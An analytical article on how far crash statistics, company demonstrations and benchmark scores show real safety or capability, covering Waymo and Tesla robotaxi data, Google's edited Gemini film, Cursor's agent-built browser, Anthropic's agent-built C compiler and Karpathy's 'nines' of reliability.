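Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 others, another road user hit it from a different direction. The reviewers found only one case in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might reasonably share the blame. In that crash, the Waymo braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before striking a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says a human could not have stopped as quickly, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* found much the same pattern in an earlier six-month period. Both reviews rely heavily on Waymo's own accounts.

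Most of the mistakes the reviewers did find involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. More than two minutes later an SUV tried to get around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

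That crash would not appear in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which excludes freeways and any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. The second exclusion is reasonable because police records don't usually list a vehicle that wasn't hit, so the human figures omit such cases too. But a car that stops where it shouldn't can cause a crash without being touched, and if robotaxis do this more often than people, the published rates won't reflect it.

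A crash count also doesn't reflect what the car does afterwards. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car off. Cruise's car had done harm by moving after a collision, while this one did harm by staying still, but each incident adds one injury to the total.

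Other faults may never cause a crash. Waymo has issued recalls over how its cars behave around school buses and on flooded roads, and in November 2026 California barred it from freeways after incidents at construction sites. A car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing, or drives into a closed lane without hitting anything, does not change the crash rate. Regulators have good reason to act before someone is hurt, particularly when every car in the fleet may make the same mistake.

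A low average crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways, where stopping is more dangerous and collisions happen at higher speeds. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so California can't use the company's 82% reduction in injury crashes to judge whether the cars are ready to return to freeways.

Jang used 648 crashes and 116 million miles of driving to estimate how much weight an insurer should give each city's own record when pricing insurance for Waymo's cars. Even in the four cities where Waymo had driven most, the local record warranted a weight of only 12% to 46%, with the rest going to the record of the wider fleet. A city that Waymo has just entered has no local record, so an insurer has to judge how closely its streets resemble those where the cars have already driven.

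## Tesla's miles-per-crash figures and its Austin robotaxis

Waymo compares human drivers with driverless cars, but Tesla's best-known safety figures describe cars with a human driver. They come from owners using the driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car using FSD was ten times safer. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, in Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the company now claims nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have.

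### What Tesla counts as a crash

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for miles driven per crash with Autopilot on. InsideEVs reports 3.35 million miles for the third quarter of 2018 and 7.44 million for the first quarter of 2025, compared with 1.51 million for Teslas driven without Autopilot in that same 2025 quarter. But Autopilot was meant for highways, where cars crash less per mile, so some of the gap came from where people used it.

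Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, estimated how much road type and drivers' ages affect Tesla's crash figures in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2024). In Tesla's figures, cars on Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. After he adjusted for how much of each group's driving was on freeways, the reduction was 10%. He also estimated that adjusting for drivers' ages would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%.

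Tesla changed its method in November 2025. The new figures leave out Autopilot and separate highways from other roads, which fixes part of the problem. In *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, O'Kane (2025) reported the first results for North America as about 5 million miles per major collision and 1.5 million per minor collision.

A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use safety device. Tesla counts it against FSD, regardless of fault, if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the counts behind the company's February 2026 figures.

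| Type of driving | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 |
| All US vehicles (Tesla's estimate) | nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 |

A few months later, Tesla's figure for FSD was 5.5 million miles, according to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*.

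### From eight times to two

In the February figures, cars using FSD went eight times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle. But Teslas with active safety features went 3.3 times as far even when a person was driving with FSD off, so FSD can account for at most the remaining factor of 2.4.

Part of the rest of Tesla's claimed advantage comes from comparing different kinds of crash. Tesla counts its own collisions when an airbag or similar device goes off, but its national figure counts vehicles in crashes after which at least one car needed a tow. Many of those crashes aren't severe enough to set off an airbag. The federal data also record airbag deployments, so Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, used them to make a direct comparison with Tesla's older figures for a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026). The claimed tenfold advantage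 fell to about threefold.

Tesla says it chose the tow-away data because they come closest to its own definition. The larger federal sample consists mostly of crashes that only damage property. Tesla also points out that many crashes are never reported to the police. It doesn't adjust for these, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Neither point explains why it didn't use the airbag data.

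The cars also differ in age. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, so many vehicles in the national figure lack automatic emergency braking. Carnegie Mellon researcher Philip Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the useful comparison is between Teslas with FSD on and Teslas with it off, which Tesla also calls the most direct comparison. This comparison removes most of the difference in age and all of the mismatch between airbags and tows, and leaves the factor of 2.4.

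The mix of roads accounts for a little more of the difference. In 2025, 63% of FSD miles in North America were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles in Teslas with active safety features, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators. Tesla estimates that, across the whole country, there is one major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and one every 505,000 miles on other roads. At those rates, a driver with the FSD road mix would have 17% fewer collisions than an equally good driver with the manual mix. Adjusting for this reduces the factor from 2.4 to about 2.

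The same document separates the results by type of road. With FSD on, major collisions were 69% less frequent on main through roads, 50% less frequent on busy urban streets and 40% less frequent on small local roads, where FSD did only 4% of its driving.

Tesla reports a higher collision rate off the highway than on it, while the national death rate is higher in rural areas. Koopman therefore suspects that Tesla's highway figures leave out dangerous rural roads. But rural driving includes both highways and small roads, and rural crashes are deadlier partly because they happen at higher speeds, so the two ratios could differ even if Tesla left nothing out.

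### Drivers who choose when to use it

A factor of two would still be a large improvement if FSD caused it. But owners decide when to switch the system on, and they may avoid using it where driving is difficult.

Suppose half of an owner's driving is easy and half is hard, with one major collision every 4 million easy miles and one every million hard miles, and FSD changes neither rate. The owner uses it for 80% of the easy miles and 20% of the hard ones. The car then averages 2.5 million miles per collision with FSD on and about 1.2 million with it off, so FSD looks more than twice as safe as manual driving even though it prevents no collisions. If the owner instead uses it for 60% of the easy miles and 40% of the hard ones, miles per collision are about 27% higher with FSD on than with it off.

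Nobody outside Tesla can tell how strong this selection effect is. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and calls the results observational associations, but it omits these caveats from its advertising. It also hasn't shown that owners who use FSD drive as carefully as owners who don't, or that they live in similar places.

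If a driver turns FSD off to avoid a hazard and hits something six seconds later, Tesla doesn't count the collision against FSD. Federal rules would require Tesla to report the crash if it was serious enough, because they cover crashes up to 30 seconds after the system was in use. Tesla's figures may also omit some severe crashes that destroy the car's ability to send data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it received no data. Manually driven Teslas would lose data this way too, so the omissions would distort Tesla's comparison with the whole country more than its comparison among Teslas.

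A rough check suggests that the five-second limit doesn't exclude an enormous number of collisions. Motorhead counts 950 federal reports of airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems between January and September 2026. Owners drove about 20 million FSD miles a day early in the year. At that pace, they would have driven about 5.5 billion miles in those nine months, or about 5.7 million miles per airbag crash. That is close to Tesla's own figure, although the federal reports also come from Tesla and may include crashes on Autopilot.

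The hardest problem is that human drivers prevent some of the crashes. In its European submission, Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for its low collision rates. If drivers prevented nine out of ten major collisions, FSD without a driver would have one every 530,000 miles, which is worse than Tesla's estimate for the average American vehicle. The true share could be higher or lower, and Tesla's miles-per-collision figures don't measure it.

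Tesla also reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one such collision every 264,000 miles. The engineers were supervising the system, and Tesla decided which collisions it had caused.

Two senators wrote to NHTSA to ask whether it had ever checked Tesla's claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The senators noted that the agency treats its crash reports as an early warning of defects and doesn't design them for comparing safety records. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions about its method.

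### Fourteen crashes in Austin

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. An employee rode in each car as a safety monitor, usually in the front passenger seat, and could intervene. Other staff watched remotely. Former employees told Reuters that the company had spent months filming the service area and labelling its signs, lights and kerbs. Good results in Austin would therefore be weaker evidence of how the cars drive elsewhere, as with the mapped route in the 2016 film.

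By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles, or about 57,000 per crash. Tesla estimates that an average American has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so by these figures the robotaxis crashed four times as often. Compared with a national figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, they crashed more than eight times as often.

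The critics' figure has some of the same weaknesses as the company's. Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles is 17.5 per million, but if crashes occur at random, that count is compatible with a true rate between about 10 and 29 per million.

The mileage is also uncertain. Gioino put the total at about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* estimated about 500,000 at the same point from a chart in Tesla's earnings report. If Gioino's total covers only paid trips, it omits some of the driving in which crashes happened, since at least two of the 14 cars had no passengers.

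A larger problem is that the figures being compared cover different kinds of crashes. Federal rules require Tesla to report even a car that scrapes a pole at 1 mph, while the figure of one crash per 500,000 miles covers only crashes reported to the police. Tesla estimated its figure of 229,000 miles, for collisions that its cars' sensors would register as minor, by scaling up its questionable national figure for major ones. Tesla's critics biased the comparison against it by setting nearly every contact against police-reported crashes, whereas Tesla had favored FSD by comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes.

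Teoh and colleagues' figure for human drivers in Austin, about 3.5 police-reported crashes per million miles, is a better baseline. If all 14 robotaxi crashes were serious enough to report to the police, Tesla's rate was five times the human rate. If only 22% were, the share the researchers found for automated vehicles generally, Tesla's rate was about 3.9 per million, close to the human rate. The share they found in San Francisco and Austin was 19%, which would put Tesla just below the human rate.

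But those shares come from crashes between 2021 and 2024. All of Tesla's robotaxi crashes happened after NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025, which should raise the share of reported crashes that are serious. If 22 of every 100 reported crashes were police-reportable and the new rule removed 30 of the minor ones, the share would rise to 31% (22 of 70), and Tesla's rate would be about 1.6 times the human one.

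Other evidence doesn't show this rise. In Jang's data, an AI model classified 36% of incidents from 2021 to 2024 as reportable or possibly reportable. By subtraction, the share for 2025 and 2026 was 20%. Part of that later period came before the rule changed, and the mix of companies was different, so the rule may still have had the expected effect. But we can't assume that it raised Tesla's share far above 22%.

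### What the redactions hid

In early 2026 outsiders could not settle the question by reading Tesla's crash reports, because Tesla had marked every account of a robotaxi crash as confidential business information. It was the only company operating automated cars that did so. Tesla argued that competitors could use the accounts to assess its progress.

The remaining data were easy to misread. Electrek's list of the first nine crashes included a "collision with cyclist". Tesla removed the redactions in May 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarises Tesla's accounts. The cyclist was riding a pedicab that clipped the mirror of a Tesla waiting at a red light. The data could also make a crash look milder than it was. Tesla first listed a July 2025 crash as property damage only, and later changed the report to say that someone had gone to hospital.

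Because the accounts are public, anyone can apply Teoh and colleagues' test of whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Three of the 14 crashes look reportable. In one, the car climbed a kerb and hit a metal fence, slightly injuring someone. In another, an SUV ran into the back of a Tesla and the safety monitor later sought medical attention. In the third, a city bus scraped a Tesla carrying two passengers. Three more are arguable. An SUV crept into a stopped Tesla, one Tesla's mirror hit a trailer hitch, and another's hit a tow truck. The other eight include a collision with a dog that ran away, a punctured tyre and a car that touched a kerb while parking.

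Three crashes would be 3.8 per million miles and six would be 7.5, or 1.1 to 2.2 times the human rate. Other readers might classify one or two of the crashes differently. Even if three is correct, the role of chance means the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the human rate to three times it. The data therefore support neither the claim that the robotaxis crashed eight times as often as people nor any claim that they were safer. The robotaxis also had monitors whose job was to prevent crashes.

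The types of crash are more worrying than the rate. In seven of the 14 crashes, the Tesla hit a stationary object, such as a chain across a car park entrance or a pole behind the car. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, the automated car was the striking vehicle in only about one crash in ten. Part of this difference comes from the new reporting rule, which drops minor crashes caused by others and keeps those in which the automated car hits something. Even so, seven such crashes in about 800,000 miles, all at 18 mph or less, suggest that the cars had trouble judging their distance from nearby objects.

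Tesla has been less open about its customers' cars. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that redactions still limited what the public could learn about deaths involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems.

### Driving without monitors

Tesla began gradually removing the monitors on 22 January 2026 and expanded the service to Dallas and Houston in April. A Reuters reporter still saw monitors in some cars that spring. In July Tesla's AI chief told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

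The claim depends on what Tesla considers notable. Motorhead counted three driverless crashes a month from May to July in federal reports, so about six had happened by the end of June. Even if there had been no police-reportable crash, an average Austin driver would still have had a 27% chance of driving the same distance without one.

By the end of September, the driverless cars had driven nearly 2 million miles and had 24 crashes, according to Motorhead. Another 19 crashes had happened with monitors aboard, bringing the count to 43 since July 2025. The driverless rate is about 12 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range of about 8 to 18. If 29% of the driverless crashes were police-reportable, the cars' rate of such crashes would equal that of human drivers in Austin. That share is within the plausible range, so the larger total still doesn't show whether Tesla's robotaxis are safer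 than people.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids the question of which crashes human drivers report. In Teoh and colleagues' data, driverless Waymos had 372 incidents of any severity in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Tesla's rate is about 60% higher, although Tesla has had to report fewer kinds of minor crash. The comparison is rough, because the cities differ and the researchers removed incidents in car parks from Waymo's count.

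The robotaxis' crash rate seems to have fallen by more than half. If Compton's and Motorhead's mileage figures use the same definition, the fleet had about nine crashes in roughly its first 400,000 miles and 15 in the next 1.6 million. These numbers are small enough for chance to explain some of the fall. Motorhead argues that the robotaxis have become less safe, because driverless crashes rose to nine in August and six in September, but the cars were also driving much more.

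Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote employee was driving. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Tesla first identified a remote driver in the relevant field of a federal report after a crash in Houston, the third of the five (Electrek, 2026). For two of the five, Tesla mentioned the remote driver only in the written account. Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 Waymo and Zoox crash reports. Remote driving presumably makes up a tiny share of Tesla's mileage, so five crashes suggest that it is far riskier per mile than the software.

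Counts of serious crashes also need checking against the written accounts. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September 2026 incident in Dallas that Tesla reported as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The car had driven over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of the two passengers reported seeking medical care.

Headlines about the Cybercab, Tesla's new two-seat robotaxi, have the same problem. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists eight crashes in the two months after the car's launch. Only four happened in driverless service, all at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with test drivers.

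### Ten billion miles

In January 2026 Elon Musk said Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving to achieve safe unsupervised self-driving. He had earlier indicated that 6 billion would be enough, according to Electrek. Owners using FSD passed 10 billion miles later that year, but Tesla still required them to watch the road.

Musk's target makes some sense as an estimate of how much training data Tesla needs. The company trains its software on recorded driving, and more miles include more rare events. A hazard that a car meets once every 100 million miles will occur about 100 times in 10 billion miles, which may be enough for the software to learn from, but one that occurs once every 10 billion miles will appear only about once. Tesla also has to notice these events, save the recordings and use them well, so no mileage total guarantees that the software has learned enough.

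The 10 billion miles driven with FSD don't alone show that it is safe, because Tesla doesn't publish the number of deaths in crashes involving it. The distance is more than the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to measure a death rate to within 20%. At the average American rate, about 126 people would die over 10 billion miles, but we can't tell from the mileage whether the number with FSD was 20 or 200.

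Even if Tesla published the number, it would describe people and software driving together, over many versions of the software. Tesla could fairly easily test a single version, and few companies could do so as quickly. At 20 million miles a day, owners would drive a billion miles with a new version in 50 days. At the February collision rate, they would have about 190 major collisions, enough to measure the rate to within about 15%.

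More supervised miles can't solve the first problem, because the driver is still there to prevent crashes. Better evidence would include how often drivers had to take over and what would probably have happened if they hadn't. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are less than 3% of Tesla's total, but they're much stronger evidence of how a car drives without human supervision.

Tesla tracks takeovers internally, and two large screens in its Utah office showed the miles driven between interventions. A former employee told Reuters that the figure went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Interventions also depend on drivers' habits, so this doesn't prove that FSD had stopped improving. FSD's total mileage would have reached 10 billion whether or not the software was improving.

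## Demonstrations by AI laboratories

AI companies also use films and one-off projects to show what their systems can do. On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a film called "Hands-on with Gemini". In the film, a person draws, performs tricks and asks questions aloud, and Gemini seems to watch the live video and reply almost at once. Google's staff had instead given Gemini still images from the footage and typed their questions, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

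### Google's Gemini film

*How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post Google published the same day as the film, includes many of the real prompts. In one scene of the film, a hand silently makes three gestures and Gemini quickly identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. In the blog post, Gemini mistook a single picture of the fist for someone knocking on a door. It named the game after Google showed it all three pictures together and added, "Hint: it's a game."

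In another scene Gemini seems to invent a game of guessing countries on a map, but the BBC found that Google had described the game in its prompt and given examples of right and wrong answers. Google typed out the rules for a trick with a ball under three cups and worked through two swaps before asking about a third. Chen wrote that Gemini sometimes got this wrong, especially when two empty cups were swapped, but he gave no success rate.

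The film opened with the caption "Sequences shortened throughout", according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Viewers who clicked "more" under the film could read that Google had reduced delays and shortened Gemini's answers, and follow a link to the blog post. Someone who read both notices but not the post would still have thought that Gemini was watching a video.

Fortune (2023) quotes Sissie Hsiao, who ran Google's Bard chatbot, saying that Google's Gemini film was "completely real", including all the prompts and responses. The responses probably were real, but the claim about the prompts is harder to defend. The person in the film asks only whether some drawings of planets are in the right order, while the prompt typed into Gemini also included an instruction to consider their distance from the sun. TechCrunch, which called the film fake, reports that a Google executive later posted a version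 without that hint. In that version, Google had told Gemini beforehand that it was an expert on planets.

The table compares Google's film with Tesla's film of 2016.

| | Tesla's film | Google's film |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Drove the route on real roads | Answered typed questions about still images |
| Preparation not shown | 3D mapping of the route | Hints, rules and worked examples |
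| Selection | Several takes to get a clean run | "Some of our favorite interactions" |
| Failures made public | Takeovers, in a state filing published over three months later | Mistakes in the cup game, in a blog post the same day |

Tesla's film is evidence that the car could complete the drive once. Gemini never held the live conversation about a video that Google's film appears to show, so the film isn't evidence that it could. But Google disclosed its method the day it released the film, while Tesla's use of a mapped route became public only years later.

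An American advertising watchdog later asked Google whether the film accurately showed how Gemini responded. Google agreed to remove it from search results and keep it viewable alongside the blog post, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). The watchdog did not rule on whether the film was misleading.

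### Cursor's web browser

In January 2026 Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, wrote on X that AI agents had run for a week without human intervention and built a web browser that "kind of works". An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Outsiders could test the claim because Cursor published the code. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the post had more than 6 million views. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin, the project's engineer, wrote that hundreds of agents had produced over a million lines of code, and he called the task "building a web browser from scratch".

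Lin's post gave no instructions for running the browser and no measure of how well it worked. Two days later the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) tried to build it, and described the result in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. The build stopped with 34 errors, and the blogger could not find a version among the latest 100 that built cleanly. Cursor then added instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) followed them on 19 January and got a working browser, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The browser displayed Google's home page and his own site legibly, with a few obvious faults such as a huge plus sign beside the search button.

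Both reports can be right. In an interview published as *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin explained that he let agents save code with small errors because requiring perfect code every time slowed the whole project. Agents usually fixed an error within a few versions, while new errors appeared elsewhere. Someone who downloaded the code at a random time could therefore easily get a version that didn't build. Cursor's post included images of the browser working but did not identify a version that would reproduce them.

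The claim of no human intervention was true only of the week-long run, when Lin's team could stop the agents but not steer them. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes several earlier ways of organising the agents that failed, and says that his team changed the instructions as the project developed. He writes that "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans". Similarly, Otto's truck drove itself on the day of its beer delivery in Colorado, but people had spent a month preparing it.

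The browser was also not built entirely "from scratch". The agents used existing software for parts of it, including some page layout that Lin thought they should perhaps have written themselves. One agent had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because the browser's own engine for it wasn't finished. Still, Willison concluded from the visible faults that the agents had not simply put a new interface on an existing browser engine. Three months later, Cursor's chief operating officer still described the browser as "from scratch", though he also mentioned "a lot of bugs", according to *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor while grappling with* (Buntz, 2026).

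The exact cost of the experiment is unknown, but Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices. The firm, which sells code audits, gave the browser 1.3 out of 5 for how easily programmers could maintain it, which puts it in the bottom 5% of systems the firm sees. Lin never meant people to use the browser, so the score doesn't make the experiment a failure, but it matters to a manager who hears about the demonstration and wonders whether to replace a software team.

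A million lines of code, like a million miles driven, is a measure of activity. Later in January, Willison (2026) described an engineer who used one agent to build a basic page renderer in three days, with 20,000 lines of code. The two projects may have differed in scope, but their line counts don't show which program works better.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Anthropic was more open about the failures in its own demonstration, published in February 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in two weeks. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. This one had 100,000 lines and could build Linux, a widely used operating system, for three families of processor. The agents cost just under $20,000 to run, not counting Carlini's time.

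Carlini put most of his effort into the tests that told the agents whether their code worked. When they began to break old features while adding new ones, he built stricter automatic checks. When all 16 got stuck on the same fault while compiling Linux, he wrote a tool that compiled most of the files with GCC, the standard free compiler, and the rest with the new one. Each agent could then look for a different fault. Most software projects don't have a finished program that does the same job to check against, so the result is weaker evidence of what agents could do without one.

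The same post lists what went wrong. On PCs, some of Linux's start-up code must fit into 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took more than 60, so GCC compiled that code instead. Anthropic's film of the compiler also relied on GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Carlini says that earlier Claude models were barely able to produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 produced one that couldn't handle large projects. Readers therefore learn something about earlier attempts, as viewers of Tesla's film would have if it had shown a take number, but Carlini doesn't say how many times Opus 4.6 attempted the project.

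Outsiders confirmed much of this and found more. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that the compiler translated all 2,844 C files in a version of Linux without an error, but the linker then failed with about 40,800 errors. The tester blamed faulty information in the compiler's output. In his film, Carlini used GCC's tools for the last steps, so a difference in tools may explain why he got a working system and the tester did not.

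The speed of the compiled programs varied widely between tests. SQLite, a small database program, gave correct answers but took over two hours to do what a version compiled with GCC without optimisation did in ten seconds, or 737 times as long. A single query accounted for about 98% of that time, and the rest of the test took roughly 10 to 15 times as long as with GCC. *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* found that another program ran 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised version. *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical Chips and Cheese article with real measurements, found an average performance loss of more than 70% across eight standard test programs, one of which crashed every time on an Arm processor.

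The compiler also failed on the example in its own instructions, a program that prints "Hello world", on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux. It didn't look in the right folders for some standard files. We would expect a person who could write a compiler for Linux to get "Hello world" working. A demonstration of something difficult encourages us to expect the same of an AI system, but in this case that expectation was wrong.

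Carlini wanted to find out what models can "just barely achieve" now, to prepare for what they will "reliably achieve" later. He didn't present the compiler as a finished product. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, called it "a milestone" in a review that skybrian quotes in *The Claude C Compiler*. One success is good evidence of what models can barely achieve.

### When one success is enough

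On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

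The proof would be just as correct if Claude had failed many times first. Retakes made Tesla's film misleading because viewers wanted to know how the car would do on other drives. But a mathematician who uses the Riemann hypothesis needs only this one proof, which will remain correct.

The proof also shows that Claude could help to reach such a result, but not how often it would succeed on other famous problems or how much it would depend on the person using it. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The public would have seen the same proof whether Claude could solve half of all such problems or one in fifty. A university deciding whether to pay for an attempt on another conjecture would need to know roughly what the success rate was.

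Most software is harder to check than a proof. Tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. Anthropic's compiler, for example, passed 99% of the tests in most test suites before users discovered the "Hello world" failure.

### Demonstrations that report a rate

Some demonstrations come with a success rate. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That figure is stronger evidence if it comes from more attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%.

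The test conditions matter as much as the failure rate. A factory manager would want to know how varied the parts were, whether anyone reset the robot between attempts, and whether dropping a part and picking it up again counted as a success. If the robot handled one part a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift. That might be acceptable if each failure left a part on the floor, but not if each one stopped the production line.

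The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. It reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate on those tasks is probably between 51% and 71%. The range for a new task would be wider, because a model with this score could succeed about 61% of the time at every task, or always succeed at six and almost always fail at the other four.

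The lower score is in some ways the better evidence, because the tester did not make the model and reported the number of attempts. But a simulated robot doesn't face worn joints or slippery parts, so the score is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a factory. The two results also can't show which system is better, because one robot did a particular job on a real production line and the other attempted ten different tasks in simulation.

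### Karpathy's nines

Andrej Karpathy led the AI work on Tesla's Autopilot for about five years. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an impressive demonstration comes early in building a reliable product. A system that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% has three. In his experience, each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He estimated that his team got through two or three nines in his time there.

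By this rule, a team whose robot works 90% of the time but needs to work 99.999% of the time has done a fifth of the work. The amount of testing needed grows faster than the engineering work. Showing that a system works at least 99% of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure, by the rule of three, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. Karpathy thought serious software had the same problem as driving, because one mistake can expose the private data of millions of people.

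His rule is one engineer's impression, and the number of nines depends on what counts as an attempt. A car that completes 99.9% of its miles without a failure has three nines per mile but two per ten-mile trip. Even so, the rule fits much of the evidence from driving. Tesla's prototype completed its filmed route in 2016, but ten years later Tesla still required owners to watch the road.

The best objection is that software can often try again after a mistake, while a car that hits someone can't undo the collision. If an agent gets a task right half the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 99.9% chance of including at least one correct answer. Cursor's agents used their tools about 10 million times in a week, so they must have made many mistakes, and the browser worked because they corrected many of them.

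But a person or program has to recognise the correct answer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and wrongly accepts one in a hundred bad ones. An agent that is right half the time and keeps trying until the checker accepts its work will deliver a correct answer 99% of the time. If the agent is right only one time in ten, that falls to 92%. Lean's checker makes mistakes so rarely that Karpathy's rule hardly matters for proofs. For ordinary software, much of the work of adding nines goes into the tests instead of the agent, and Carlini spent most of his time on them. He warns that it is easy to see tests pass and wrongly assume the job is done.

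Another objection is that AI has repeatedly improved faster than people expected. In early January 2026, Willison predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. Within weeks, he wrote that he might have been off by three years. Carlini had not expected a compiler like his to be possible so early in 2026.

This is a good reason not to turn Karpathy's rule into a timetable. He said that each nine takes the same amount of work, but each could take less time if AI agents do more of that work. However, Willison and Carlini were surprised by what AI could do at all, which is a different question from how often it succeeds. Running the compiler project ten times with the same model would have cost about $200,000 and given a first estimate of the success rate. Even if all ten attempts had succeeded, the true rate could still have been as low as 74%.

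## Headline benchmark scores and intervention counts for AI models

A benchmark, a standard test for AI models, avoids the main weakness of a demonstration because it includes many tasks and records the failures. But the score still depends on choices that a headline leaves out, such as how much the model was allowed to remember, how many tries it got and which version the company entered.

### Two scores for one model

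In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 70.3% with another, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to discover each game's rules and goal by making moves.

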